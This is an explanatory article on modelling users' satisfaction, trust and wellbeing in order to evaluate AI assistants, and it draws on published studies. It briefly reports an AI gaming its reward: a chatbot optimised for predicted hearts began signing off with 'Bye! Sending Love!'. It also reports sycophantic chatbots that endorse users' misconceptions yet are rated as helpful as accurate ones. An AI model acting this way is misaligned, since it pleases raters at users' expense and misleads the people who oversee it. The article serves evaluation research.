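# Using learned models of human states to extend human evaluation of AI systems

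## What a model of human states is and why evaluators use one

A model of human states is a computer program that estimates something about a person that nobody can observe directly, such as satisfaction, trust or mental workload. It does this from data that can be recorded, such as the words the person typed, where they looked on a page, or the electrical activity of their brain. Psychologists have used such programs for decades. People who evaluate AI systems use them for a narrower purpose. They can find out how a system affects only a few of its users, so they use a model to estimate how it affects the rest.

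Users rarely rate an AI system's replies, even when it takes a single click. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google over nine weeks as they used a coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every reply. They held about 6,300 conversations and pressed a button in about 120 of them, or 2%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one message in a thousand on Meta's chatbot gets a heart. Asking outright helps, but most users still don't answer. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) analysed a cooking and DIY assistant on Amazon's Alexa that requested a rating from 1 to 5 at the end of each conversation, and it got one in only 16.7% of 30,000 conversations. The people who answered also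 don't seem to be a cross-section of users. Their ratings cluster at 1 and 5, and Ferreira and colleagues infer that people mostly rate after a very good or very bad experience.

Evaluators can ask participants in a controlled study about their states, because the participants have agreed to answer questions. But such studies take time. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied 981 people for 28 days to look for changes in loneliness and emotional dependence, not counting the time for recruitment and analysis. The developer may have replaced the model by the time a study is finished. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists as a threat to such trials that findings on one version may not hold for the next.

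*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial's publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. A good part of the 21 months comes from the choice of an old model. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% tested a family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions. Trials that named a family still under development lagged no further behind than other kinds of study, though there were only 22 of them, so trial length may also matter. The case for state models is therefore a little weaker than the 21-month figure suggests, but a team that must choose among several candidate versions this week still can't wait a month for each.

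### The basic terms, with an example

The running example is an invented assistant whose maker has 10,000 conversations that nobody rated and 400 others, chosen at random, that users rated from 1 to 5. Every user the maker asked gave a rating, which no real company can count on.

A *human state* is a condition of a person that an AI system may affect and that nobody can observe directly. Here it is the user's satisfaction. A *human signal* is something observable that carries information about the state, such as the rating in this example, or a reaction, a choice or a brain recording in other cases. A *state model* is a trained or prompted model that predicts a state or a signal from a conversation, a text or a recording. The maker's state model gives every conversation a score between 1 and 5. When the maker uses that score in place of a user's rating, the score is a *proxy*. The 400 conversations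 with both a rating and a score are the *calibration sample*.

The maker uses a model because 400 random ratings give an unbiased overall average but are too few for most finer questions. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the margin of error on their average is about 1.96 × 1.2/√400, or 0.12 points either way, which is good enough for a headline figure. If the maker compares two versions with 400 ratings each, the margin on the difference is 0.17, so a real improvement of 0.1 could easily go undetected. If 2% of conversations concern medication, the maker has only eight ratings for them and a margin of more than 0.8, while 200 conversations on the same subject remain unrated in the larger set. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for evaluation in general, where human labels cost too much at this level of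 detail and automated ratings often disagree with people.

The calibration sample shows how much the model's scores and the users' ratings disagree. *Correlation*, a number from −1 to 1, indicates whether conversations with higher scores also tend to have higher ratings. *Calibration* is whether the scores are right at face value, so that users' ratings average about 4 among conversations the model scores near 4. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose the users' ratings of the 400 conversations average 3.6 and the model's scores for them average 4.0. The model then overstates satisfaction by 0.4 points on average, however high the correlation, and the maker has to allow for this when it averages the scores of the other 10,000. A model that gave every conversation a 3.6 would get the average exactly right but wouldn't help find the conversations that went badly.

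### From output to prediction

Between the assistant and the score there is a chain:

AI output → human state → human signal → prediction

Error can enter at each arrow.

What the assistant writes is only one cause of how the user feels. Nam and colleagues mention personality and stress as others. They add that a developer may be frustrated by a correct reply they don't understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. The feeling is real in such cases, but it is a mistake to treat it as evidence that the reply was good or bad. Comparisons between users have a similar problem. In the Alexa data, people who completed a task gave an average rating of 4.17, while people who never started one gave an average of 3.05. The assistant's guidance may have pleased those who finished, or people who arrived with a definite recipe in mind may have been more likely both to finish and to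 give generous ratings.

The second arrow is the step at which a person does or doesn't turn a state into a signal. This is where ratings pile up at 1 and 5. It also raises the question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a score measures the state it is named after. Both questionnaires and models can lack it. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* gives the example of a widely used stress scale for which researchers have no agreed cutoff. A model validated only by its agreement with such a scale inherits the scale's defects. AI evaluation has a poor record on construct validity. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, roughly 22% of which did not define what they measure. Those benchmarks measure models' abilities, and a user's state of mind is hardly easier to define.

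Evaluators can make the second arrow worse by substituting a stranger's rating for the user's. Ferreira and colleagues gave three annotators the transcripts of 100 rated conversations and asked them to rate each one from the user's point of view. The annotators agreed well with one another (a correlation of 0.70) but poorly with the users (0.24). The explanation offered, that annotators are stricter, can't fully explain this disagreement. The annotators' average rating is given as 2.7 and the users' as 3.4, but the sample contains 20 conversations at each rating from 1 to 5, so the users' average within it must be 3.0, which reduces the difference to 0.3 points. The annotators were probably also responding to different things than the users were. A state model trained on labels like these could therefore reproduce them almost perfectly and still predict the users' own ratings poorly.

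The third arrow represents the model's own error. Nam and colleagues prompted a language model to classify the sentiment of each message that followed one of the assistant's replies, assuming that an irritated follow-up points to a bad reply. At first the model often mistook pasted error messages for anger, so they used a second prompt to separate the human's words from the log. In the end, its labels matched those of two human readers in 75% of cases. That figure covers only this last arrow. The association between sentiment and the developers' own thumbs ratings was statistically significant, but with only 32 usable turns, the evidence for it is thin.

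Sometimes the record leaves out important information. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) concerns the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. Methods that used only the query and the summary predicted satisfaction less well than a method that also used what the searcher did next.

### Two kinds of state model

Existing models infer a person's state from a record the person leaves. *Psychological Measurement in the Information Age* (D'Mello, Tay and Southwell, 2022) explains the method with a standard case from psychology, mind wandering. Volunteers read a text while a camera tracks their eyes, and they occasionally report whether their thoughts had drifted. A learning algorithm looks for gaze patterns that go with the reports. The resulting model then estimates mind wandering in new readers, who report nothing. For chatbots, the record is usually the conversation.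 Phang and colleagues wrote 25 short prompts, each used to have a language model check for one emotional cue, such as words that suggest loneliness. They ran about 36 million of these classifications on over 3 million ChatGPT conversations, which no human read. They treat the results as a statistical description of how people use the product and don't claim precision about any one exchange.

A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the user in a conversation with the system under test. It produces the record itself and can also report how satisfied "it" is when asked. The easy way to build one is to train it to imitate what real users write. *HumanLM* (2026) argues that this teaches the model surface features. In the paper's illustration, the imitator learned a user's fondness for emojis but missed the point of what the user would have said, so *HumanLM* trains a model to generate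 a hidden state before the reply. Simulation is appealing because it is fast. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) hope for estimates of long-run effects "in days of compute rather than months of fieldwork". They also warn that a simulator may share the blind spots of the system it is supposed to test, and so they rule out simulators as the sole evidence for a deployment decision. The risk is greater for simulated users than for models that work from a record, because a record at least begins with something a person did.

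### How the practice developed

Computers began to measure psychology in text by counting words. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, trace this to the General Inquirer, a 1960s program with lists of thousands of words sorted by psychological theme. Experts wrote those lists. Later programs learned from examples which patterns matter, and by 2022 D'Mello and colleagues could cite models of sleep stage from brain recordings, pain from brain scans and depression from Twitter posts. They expect models to be more accurate for states induced in a laboratory than for those that arise naturally in everyday life, and they hold that, other things being equal, the quality of the human annotations matters most. Language models then removed the need for a training set. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* contrasts older systems, trained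 on Facebook likes and posts paired with questionnaire results, with models that can estimate personality from a prompt alone.

Low and colleagues argue that validation has not kept up. Researchers typically check whether a model's output matches human labels on texts outside the training data. This is a demanding test of prediction, and a better one than a correlation computed on the training data. But psychologists would expect more of a questionnaire, such as stable results and coverage of the full range of ways people express a condition.

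Research on dialogue systems came to the same idea by its own route. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed to predict user satisfaction with spoken systems, such as a telephone service for train times, from facts about the dialogue:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures how often the system and the user exchanged the right information, corrected for chance. Each cᵢ is a cost, for example the number of utterances used to repair misunderstandings, and N puts these quantities on a common scale. The weights α and wᵢ come from a regression on satisfaction surveys. In a worked example with hypothetical data for 16 users, task success got a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, and together they accounted for 92% of the variance in satisfaction. Walker and colleagues write that once an evaluator has the weights, satisfaction ratings "no longer need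 to be collected".

They immediately warned against applying the formula to other systems or tasks. The warning was sound, since *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that a model fitted to novices' dialogues failed to predict experienced users' ratings. Neural networks later replaced the regression. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) compares PARADISE with three satisfaction models from 2020 to 2022, and only PARADISE relied on direct feedback from the people who had held the conversations. Losing that feedback is a real loss, given how poorly Ferreira's annotators matched the users.

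The first of two more recent tools is the *reward model*, which comes from *training on human feedback*. People compare or rate a language model's answers, the reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. The reward model that Han and colleagues built at Meta takes a stretch of conversation and a reply, and returns the probability that the user will give the reply a heart. It is effectively a state model, though "signal model" is more exact, because giving a heart is not the same as being satisfied.

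The second tool, the *LLM judge*, is a language model prompted to score another model's output or a conversation. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), for example, prompts GPT-3.5 to classify the user at the end of a conversation as satisfied, dissatisfied or neutral, with a one-sentence definition of each. This short prompt replaces thousands of annotations. LLM judges' verdicts differ systematically from human ones. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) models these differences for six judges on two benchmarks, and the corrected scores agree better with people's.

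A reward model is used both to evaluate an AI system and to train it, which exposes it to *Goodhart's law*: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose the state model of the invented assistant gives slightly too much credit for a cheerful goodbye. If the maker only monitors one version, the error is a few hundredths of a point. If the maker picks the highest-scoring of fifty versions, or trains on the score, it tends to get the version with the most cheerful goodbyes. Han and colleagues saw this happen when they optimized too strongly for predicted hearts, and their chatbot began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

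## Choosing the human state and the signals that will stand for it

Before any modelling, a team should decide which human state it wants to improve, in which people, over what period, and compared with what. It can predict heart or thumb reactions very well without ever making this decision.

Mondal and Bhardwaj give a formula that makes these parts explicit. It defines the usefulness of an AI system as the change in what a person is able to do:

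U(u, G, y, D, t) = C_after(u, G, y, D, t) − C_before(u, G, D, t)

Here u is the user, G the goal, y the AI system, D the setting and t the time of measurement. C is a list of measurements, such as the quality of a decision and how much the user remembers afterwards. An evaluator interested in satisfaction or wellbeing would measure something else but would have to specify the same variables.

The comparison is easy to get wrong because C_before can mean two things. Suppose a man uses the invented assistant for a month to write letters in his second language. An evaluator can measure the assistant's immediate help by comparing these letters with ones he writes without it on the same day. To measure a lasting change in the man, the evaluator has to compare what he can write alone at the end of the month with what he could write alone at the start. The first comparison could make the assistant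 look useful while the second could still show that he learned nothing. Mondal and Bhardwaj list cases from education and programming in which evaluators mistook immediate help for lasting ability.

They also object to averaging too early. Their hypothetical coding assistant affects senior, junior and security engineers, managers, and the software's users. An average over all of them could rise while the junior engineers' skills declined.

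For the invented assistant, a usable target might be tenants' satisfaction with a conversation about a dispute with a landlord, at the time the conversation ends, compared with the version now in service. This target is narrow, and a maker that has written it down can't later present the result as evidence that the tenants were better off.

### One conversation, four outcomes

A tenant gets a letter from her former landlord demanding money for damage, and she asks the assistant whether she has to pay. The assistant gets the time limit wrong and tells her, kindly and clearly, that the landlord has waited too long to claim. She thanks it, gives it a 5 and sleeps properly for the first time that week.

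The tenant is highly satisfied, but the task failed because she wanted to know whether she owed the money and now believes something false. Her reliance was also poor. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting or checking it when it is wrong, and she accepted wrong advice. Her wellbeing has improved, though that may not last if the landlord sues. A truthful answer would probably have lowered her satisfaction and her wellbeing that night, but improved task success and reliance.

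Experiments have found the same kind of split. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025), 24 novices debugged machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The novices did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot and relied on bad advice more often. Yet they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. A sample of 24 could miss a small difference in ratings, but it was large enough to detect the difference in performance.

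In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one language model under several sets of instructions. On a benchmark where a simulated user keeps pushing a false answer, the version told to put accuracy before agreement ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the model without added instructions. People who discussed policy questions with the accurate version were less satisfied (3.76 out of 5, against 4.41) and trusted it less. A separate group used the same versions for feedback on emails, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions. The study therefore measured accuracy, user ratings and draft quality on three different tasks. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so people may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement.

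Trust is an especially poor substitute for appropriate reliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, found that when the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right answer. The odds of a correct answer fell by about 31% for each additional unit of trust (coefficient −0.37). When the chatbot was right, higher trust was not associated with lower odds of a correct answer. An evaluator who knows only how much people trust a system therefore can't tell whether that trust helps them.

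The state that matters may belong to someone other than the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a flattering AI's answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more, but the AI made them less inclined to act well towards others.

### What each signal covers

| Signal | Coverage | Delay | Who supplies it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
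| Requested rating | People who answer: 16.7% of conversations with the Alexa assistant | Seconds to minutes | The user | People who don't answer; faults the user didn't notice |
| Voluntary reaction, such as a thumb or a heart | About 2% of conversations with Google's coding assistant | Seconds | Users with a strong enough reaction | Mild or mixed feelings; often, which part of the conversation the user meant |
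| Behaviour, such as correcting the assistant or returning | Nearly every logged conversation | Seconds for a correction, days or weeks for a return | The user, without intending to | The reason for it |
| Expert judgment | As many cases as the budget allows | Days to weeks | A third party | The user's circumstances and what happened afterwards |
| Physiological recording, such as heart rate or brain activity | Volunteers who wear sensors | Almost none, apart from analysis | The volunteer's body | What the person is reacting to |

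Behavioural signals cover almost everybody, but evaluators often can't tell whether more of a behaviour is good. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, describes a small group of heavily dependent users who consulted it compulsively, including on whether to shower or eat first. An evaluator who treated return visits as a sign of satisfaction would count these people among the most satisfied users. Conversation length can miss differences in satisfaction. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, the average number of exchanges stayed between 3.28 and 3.57 for every version, although satisfaction differed by more than half a point. The study capped discussions at seven turns, so length had little room to vary.

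Trends in voluntary reactions are also hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that worrying conversations became more common among those that Claude users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether the assistant had changed, users had become more open, or different people had started giving ratings.

### What the person knows

Users can react only to what they notice. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little charting experience made charts with ChatGPT and reported satisfaction of 3.93 out of 5, but the charts averaged 2.4 design flaws, and the researchers saw only three attempts to verify data. Similarly, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that participants found inaccurate medical answers from an AI about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

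People's answers about an AI system change when they learn whether it was correct. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants found out whether a chatbot's answers had been correct and then rated how willing they would be to use it again. Their average rating was 3.58 after correct answers and 1.755 after incorrect ones. The paper concludes that correctness determined willingness "almost entirely". That is a little strong, since correctness accounts for about 39% of the variance, but neither the topic nor the on-screen cues about accuracy had a significant effect. A maker that asks the same question before and after people learn whether the answers were correct is in effect using two different signals.

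Users' thumbs ratings of Claude fit this explanation. Sharma and colleagues found a higher share of thumbs-up than usual in conversations where users seemed to have adopted a false belief from the assistant. The share was well below usual where the assistant seemed to have distorted users' actions or value judgments, and users often expressed regret in those conversations. Part of that contrast comes from the method, because the classifier can detect regret only when the user voices it in the conversation, and someone who has just complained that a message "wasn't me" is unlikely to press thumbs-up.

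### Modelling what the person believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to use this dependence on knowledge. If evaluators know what a person believed the AI had done, they can attach the praise to the believed behaviour instead of the real one. The evaluator has to supply a belief model with four parts:

- Ω, the features of the AI's behaviour that the person cares about
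- Λ, the *ontology*, which gives the strength of each feature in what the AI really did
- E, the *feature belief function*, which gives the strength of each feature in what the person believes it did
- V, the set of weights that the person might put on the features

The person's actual weights, R, are unknown. The theory assumes that they add up:

true value = Σ (real strength of feature) × (weight of feature)

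feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (weight of feature)

Suppose the tenant in the earlier example cares about three features of an answer, with weights of −5 for an error, 2 for clarity and 1 for reassurance. The assistant's maker doesn't know these weights, but it has her scores for three answers, where a negative score means the answer was worse than no answer.

| Answer | Features really present | Features she believes present | Her score |
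|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord's claim is too late | Error, clarity, reassurance | Clarity, reassurance | 3 |
| How to ask for a copy of an inventory | Clarity | Clarity | 2 |
| Her notice period, contradicted by the contract in her hand | Error, clarity | Error, clarity | −3 |

The answer about the landlord is worth −5 + 2 + 1 = −2, but she rates it 3. A maker that ignored her beliefs would conclude that the answer, including its error, was good.

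A correct belief model helps, but the maker can't work out what an error is worth from the landlord and inventory answers alone. The tenant's scores for them show that clarity is worth 2 and reassurance 1, but she didn't believe either answer had an error, so an error weight of −5 or +5 would fit her scores. In the notice-period answer, clarity contributes 2 and the total is −3, so an error must be worth −5. The maker can now correctly value the landlord answer at −2, even though the tenant still thinks it was good. This case follows one of Lang and Forré's, in which a reviewer overlooks a security flaw in one piece of code and spots one in another.

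They prove in general that feedback leaves the following undetermined:

Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

Here ker(E) is the set of changes to the weights that would leave every piece of feedback the same. V keeps only the changes that the evaluator considers possible, and Λ turns them into differences in true value. If those differences are all zero, the feedback and the belief model together identify how the person values everything the AI might do. This is guaranteed if the evaluator can reproduce the features of any possible behaviour by adding and subtracting sets of features that the person has believed present. The tenant therefore has to catch some errors, but not all of them. Prior knowledge can also make up for missing feedback. In another example, a child's reactions to three stories reveal four preferences, because the evaluator already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons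 to the same degree.

All of this depends on getting the beliefs right. Suppose the maker wrongly assumes that the tenant noticed the error in the landlord answer. The maker would then infer from her three scores weights of −5 for an error, 2 for clarity and 6 for reassurance, because only a strong preference for reassurance could explain why she praised an answer she knew was wrong. Training on those weights would favour reassuring answers whether or not they were true.

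Lang and Forré allow a model that is richer than the true one, as long as it can represent everything the true one can and still leaves nothing undetermined. They suggest taking the features from inside a capable language model, then imitating the person's blind spots with a prompt or with an earlier, weaker version of the same model, but they report no experiment. For now the theory is more useful as a guide to collecting labels, because it explains why a calibration sample needs answers with faults that people can see.

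### When experts disagree

Evaluators can also ask an expert to catch problems that a user would miss. A housing lawyer would have spotted the tenant's problem at once. This works less well when the question has no settled answer, as *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found in mental health.

Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies by four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and ADHD. They scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, after practising with the scales together in a 90-minute session. Their agreement was measured by the *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087, for how well a reply explained the limits of an AI, to 0.295, for active listening. By convention,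 anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least about those on ADHD, though the average deviation for suicidal thoughts was only 0.14 points larger than for ADHD.

Averaging can hide disagreement about what a high score requires, as it can for boundaries, the factor with the lowest agreement. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A scored 4. C explained in an interview that to get a high grade, a reply had to state explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional, and very few did. A was content if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which corresponds to neither rule, and adding more psychiatrists would make the average steadier but no more meaningful.

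Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreement to three coherent outlooks. Expert A put safety first, Expert B asked whether a reply would lead someone to seek help, and Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. The ratings for boundaries support this well. The harm ratings are harder to use because the paper describes 5 as the best score in one place and higher scores as more harmful in another. Psychiatrists also often disagree about diagnoses, so experts in other fields may agree more often.

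Some of the disagreement may come from the scale itself. If the researchers had asked separately whether the AI identified itself as an AI in its reply and whether it suggested professional help, the three would probably have agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about which matters more, and a maker that averages their scores settles that question of values without noticing.

Low agreement limits how well any model trained on such labels can predict them. If one of the psychiatrists, picked at random, labels each reply, a model that perfectly predicted their shared judgment would correlate with the labels at only √0.087, or about 0.29, for boundaries and √0.295, or about 0.54, for active listening. Labels from a single expert can instead make a model look better than it is. A model that scored every reply 2 for boundaries would match C's labels 92% of the time.

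Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, keeping the ratings separate by approach, and sending cases where they disagree to a human for review. High agreement wouldn't show that the ratings capture users' states, since Ferreira's annotators agreed well with one another but matched the users' own ratings poorly.

### Checks before modelling starts

A small pilot can rule out many unsuitable signals. A signal that fails one of these checks may still suit a different target.

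- Write down in advance whether a higher value is good. Return visits fail this check as a signal of wellbeing, because contented and dependent users both come back.
- Give some people a version with known faults and see whether the signal moves. Ratings of helpfulness barely did in Bo and colleagues' experiment, so they are a bad signal of task success for novices doing that kind of work.
- Ask for a rating, tell the user whether the answer was right, and ask again. If the rating drops sharply, it measured what the user believed about the answer.
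- Look for faults that people noticed. If nobody in the 400 rated conversations ever spotted a legal error, their ratings contain no information about how much tenants mind one.
- Have two people rate the same cases, and have each rate some of them again a few weeks later. People who contradict themselves are producing noise, which more ratings will reduce. People who are consistent but contradict each other are probably applying different standards, and the maker has to choose between the standards or model them separately. The psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so their study could not make this comparison directly.
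- Compare the users who gave the signal with those who didn't, using what the log records about both, such as topic and language. If tenants in a dispute almost never leave a rating, a model trained on ratings will have learned next to nothing about them.

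## Building a model that reads a person's state from text or body signals

The maker of the invented assistant can get a state model most quickly by prompting an LLM judge. This needs no ratings, but the judge applies whatever idea of satisfaction it got from its prompt and training. The maker can instead train a classifier on conversations that users rated, so that the ratings determine what counts as satisfaction. This usually takes many ratings, and *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical requirement for a reward model in the thousands. Meta could train one on heart reactions from a busy chatbot, but the maker has only 400 ratings.

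### Learning a metric from a few dozen ratings

AutoMetrics is a method for developers in this position. It uses a small number of ratings to decide which automatic scores to trust.

A language model writes 17 candidate scorers from a description of the task. Ten of them check a single criterion, such as whether the reply answered the tenant's question. Five follow a detailed rubric, one has rated examples in its prompt, and one uses a prompt that the software has optimised. AutoMetrics adds candidates from a library of 48 existing text metrics, keeps the 30 most relevant, and runs them on the rated outputs.

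A regression then combines the scores. It puts every metric on a common scale and looks for the set of weights, w, whose combined score varies most closely with the ratings:

w* = argmax cov(Xw, y)², with the length of w fixed at 1

X contains the metrics' scores and y contains the human ratings. The solution gives each metric a weight proportional to its correlation with the ratings, so metrics with correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0 get weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0. AutoMetrics keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, fits them again, and drops any generated scorer that then has a negative weight.

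Ordinary regression would be erratic with 30 metrics and perhaps 60 ratings, because it separates the effects of metrics that rise and fall together. This method avoids that problem by not separating them. However, five near-copies of a politeness score would each get a large weight and could together outweigh all the other metrics, so someone should check the final list for near-copies.

Ryan and colleagues compared the learned metric with a prompted judge and with a small language model fine-tuned on human labels. These are the results when Qwen3-32B did the judging:

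| Task | Human signal | Prompted judge | Fine-tuned model | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | Rating from 1 to 100 | 0.294 | 0.076 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot replies | Helpfulness from 1 to 5 | 0.334 | 0.039 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | Thumbs up or down | 0.272 | 0.054 | 0.382 |
| Code suggestions | Accepted or rejected | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.276 | 0.223 | 0.365 |

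The numbers are Kendall's τ, which is the share of output pairs that the metric orders as people do minus the share it orders the opposite way. Ignoring ties, the 0.316 for simplified sentences means that the metric ordered about 66% of pairs as people did, compared with 50% for guessing.

AutoMetrics came first on every task here, but its lead over the prompted judge was very small on chatbot replies. The paper calls it the best option regardless of dataset or underlying model, but in its own results with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the learned metric for travel plans had a τ of −0.034, against 0.199 for the plain prompt. That dataset has only 72 plans, of which 37 were available for training.

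Ryan and colleagues also varied the number of ratings from 5 to 640 on three of the tasks, and the gains levelled off near 80. This is encouraging for small teams, but it only means that more ratings stopped helping this method. On code suggestions, the only task in the table with a behavioural signal, the gains levelled off while agreement with people was still poor.

With 400 ratings, the maker could use 80 to learn a metric and the other 320 to test it. It has to keep the two sets separate, because a metric chosen for agreeing with 80 ratings will look better on those 80 than on new ones. It would also have to learn and test a metric again whenever it changed the underlying language model, since Ryan and colleagues found that metrics built with one model perform worse when run with another.

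They also checked that the metrics detect faults. When a language model deliberately made outputs worse, the scores fell in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. However, these were faults a language model could think of and insert, and users may mind others. In a further trial, they used learned metrics to improve an airline-service agent, whose success rate rose from 60% to 72% on 25 test tasks. Optimising directly for task success achieved 68%. The labels in that trial were automatic checks of success, so it provides little evidence about people's reactions.

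### Repeating the measurement

A state model should give the same conversation roughly the same score each time. Psychologists call this *reliability*. They test a questionnaire by giving it to the same person twice, and an evaluator can test a language model by running it again on the same text. The scores may differ because language models usually generate words partly at random.

Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, ran three models four times each on 15 Polish call-centre calls, split into 552 segments. The models received the audio and an accurate transcript and filled in 213 measures, from word counts to empathy and personality. For each measure, the researchers calculated the intraclass correlation, this time between repeated runs of one model rather than between psychiatrists, and called 0.90 or more excellent.

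Only 31 of the 213 measures reached that level on a single run in all three models. Most of the 31 are counts or lengths, such as the number of words, turns or questions, which a simple program could calculate without error. Another 26 measures scored below 0.50 in all three.

The table shows a few of the measures, with results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o audio, in that order.

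| Measure | One run | Average of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the current turn | 0.998 / 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.999 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Mood, from negative to positive | 0.88 / 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.98 |
| Caller's frustration | 0.55 / 1.00 / 0.66 | 0.83 / 1.00 / 0.89 |
| Call-centre agent's empathy | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.70 / 0.82 / 0.79 |
| Change in mood since the previous turn | 0.05 / −0.03 / 0.25 | 0.18 / −0.14 / 0.58 |

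Averaging several runs helps because random errors partly cancel. If one run has a reliability of R, the average of k runs has a reliability of

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

A measure therefore needs only about 0.70 on a single run to pass 0.90 when four runs are averaged. With averaging, 89 of the measures, including mood, were excellent in all three models, but the empathy score still fell short.

Krzemińska and colleagues conclude that unstable measures may be useful for studying many conversations after the fact but shouldn't guide a system's response to a caller in real time. This is sensible, but their "aggregate" is an average of four runs on the same few seconds of speech. They didn't average over callers or test whether any score was accurate for an individual caller. For the maker, run-to-run noise would nearly vanish from an average over 10,000 conversations, but it would remain a serious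 problem if the maker used single scores to pick out unhappy tenants for a follow-up call.

The models scored mood fairly consistently, but the change in mood calculated from those scores was close to pure noise, as the last row of the table shows. Subtracting one score from another combines the errors of both and cancels most of what the two have in common. An evaluator who wants to know whether an assistant made people feel better therefore needs a much more reliable score than one measuring mood at a single point in time.

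High reliability doesn't make a score correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated callers' extraversion almost identically on every run (reliability 0.998), but nobody had measured how extraverted the callers were. Removing the randomness from a model's word choice would make most of its scores repeatable without making any of them more accurate. Models that each give consistent scores can also disagree with one another. Of the 31 measures with excellent single-run reliability, only nine had nearly the same values in all three models.

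A newer model is not always more consistent. The average reliability of the personality and personalisation measures fell from 0.98 in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.85 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, although most other kinds of measure improved. Newer models have since surpassed all three models, so the figures are less useful than the procedure, which a developer can repeat on its own conversations in an afternoon.

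### Agreement with customers' own ratings

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. *Convergent validity* means that the score agrees with other measurements of the same state. *Discriminant validity* means that it agrees less closely with measurements of something else. A satisfaction score that actually measured politeness might have convergent validity but lack discriminant validity.

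Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, ran both tests on 8,880 customer-support sessions at a large consumer-goods firm. Customers had rated only 537 of them. GPT-4.1 read every transcript and scored overall satisfaction, the agent, the outcome, the product, and the customer's effort, each from 1 to 5. Hong and Potteiger work for Dimension Labs, the company whose platform produced the scores, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the method works.

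The overall score correlated at 0.65 with the ratings that 385 customers gave at the end of a chat, a good result for a prompt not fitted to those ratings. Human annotators achieved 0.24 on the Alexa conversations, but the two datasets differ too much to compare the model with the annotators. Support customers often write outright that they are annoyed, which a person following a recipe may have no reason to do.

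The average error was less than a hundredth of a point, so the average score was almost identical to these customers' average rating. But the score seldom matched an individual customer's rating. It was too low in 176 sessions and too high in 140, which leaves about 69 exact matches out of 385. In a separate survey with 81 usable cases, the overall score matched the customer's rating exactly 59% of the time and came within one point 94% of the time, even though the correlation was lower, at 0.54.

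The paper also reports a correlation of 0.914, which Hong and Potteiger obtained by removing every session in which the score and the rating differed by two points or more. Removing such sessions would raise the correlation of almost any two sets of ratings. For example, if two people independently write down random numbers from 1 to 5, their numbers have a correlation of zero. If someone then deletes every pair that differs by two or more, the remaining pairs have a rank correlation of about 0.83.

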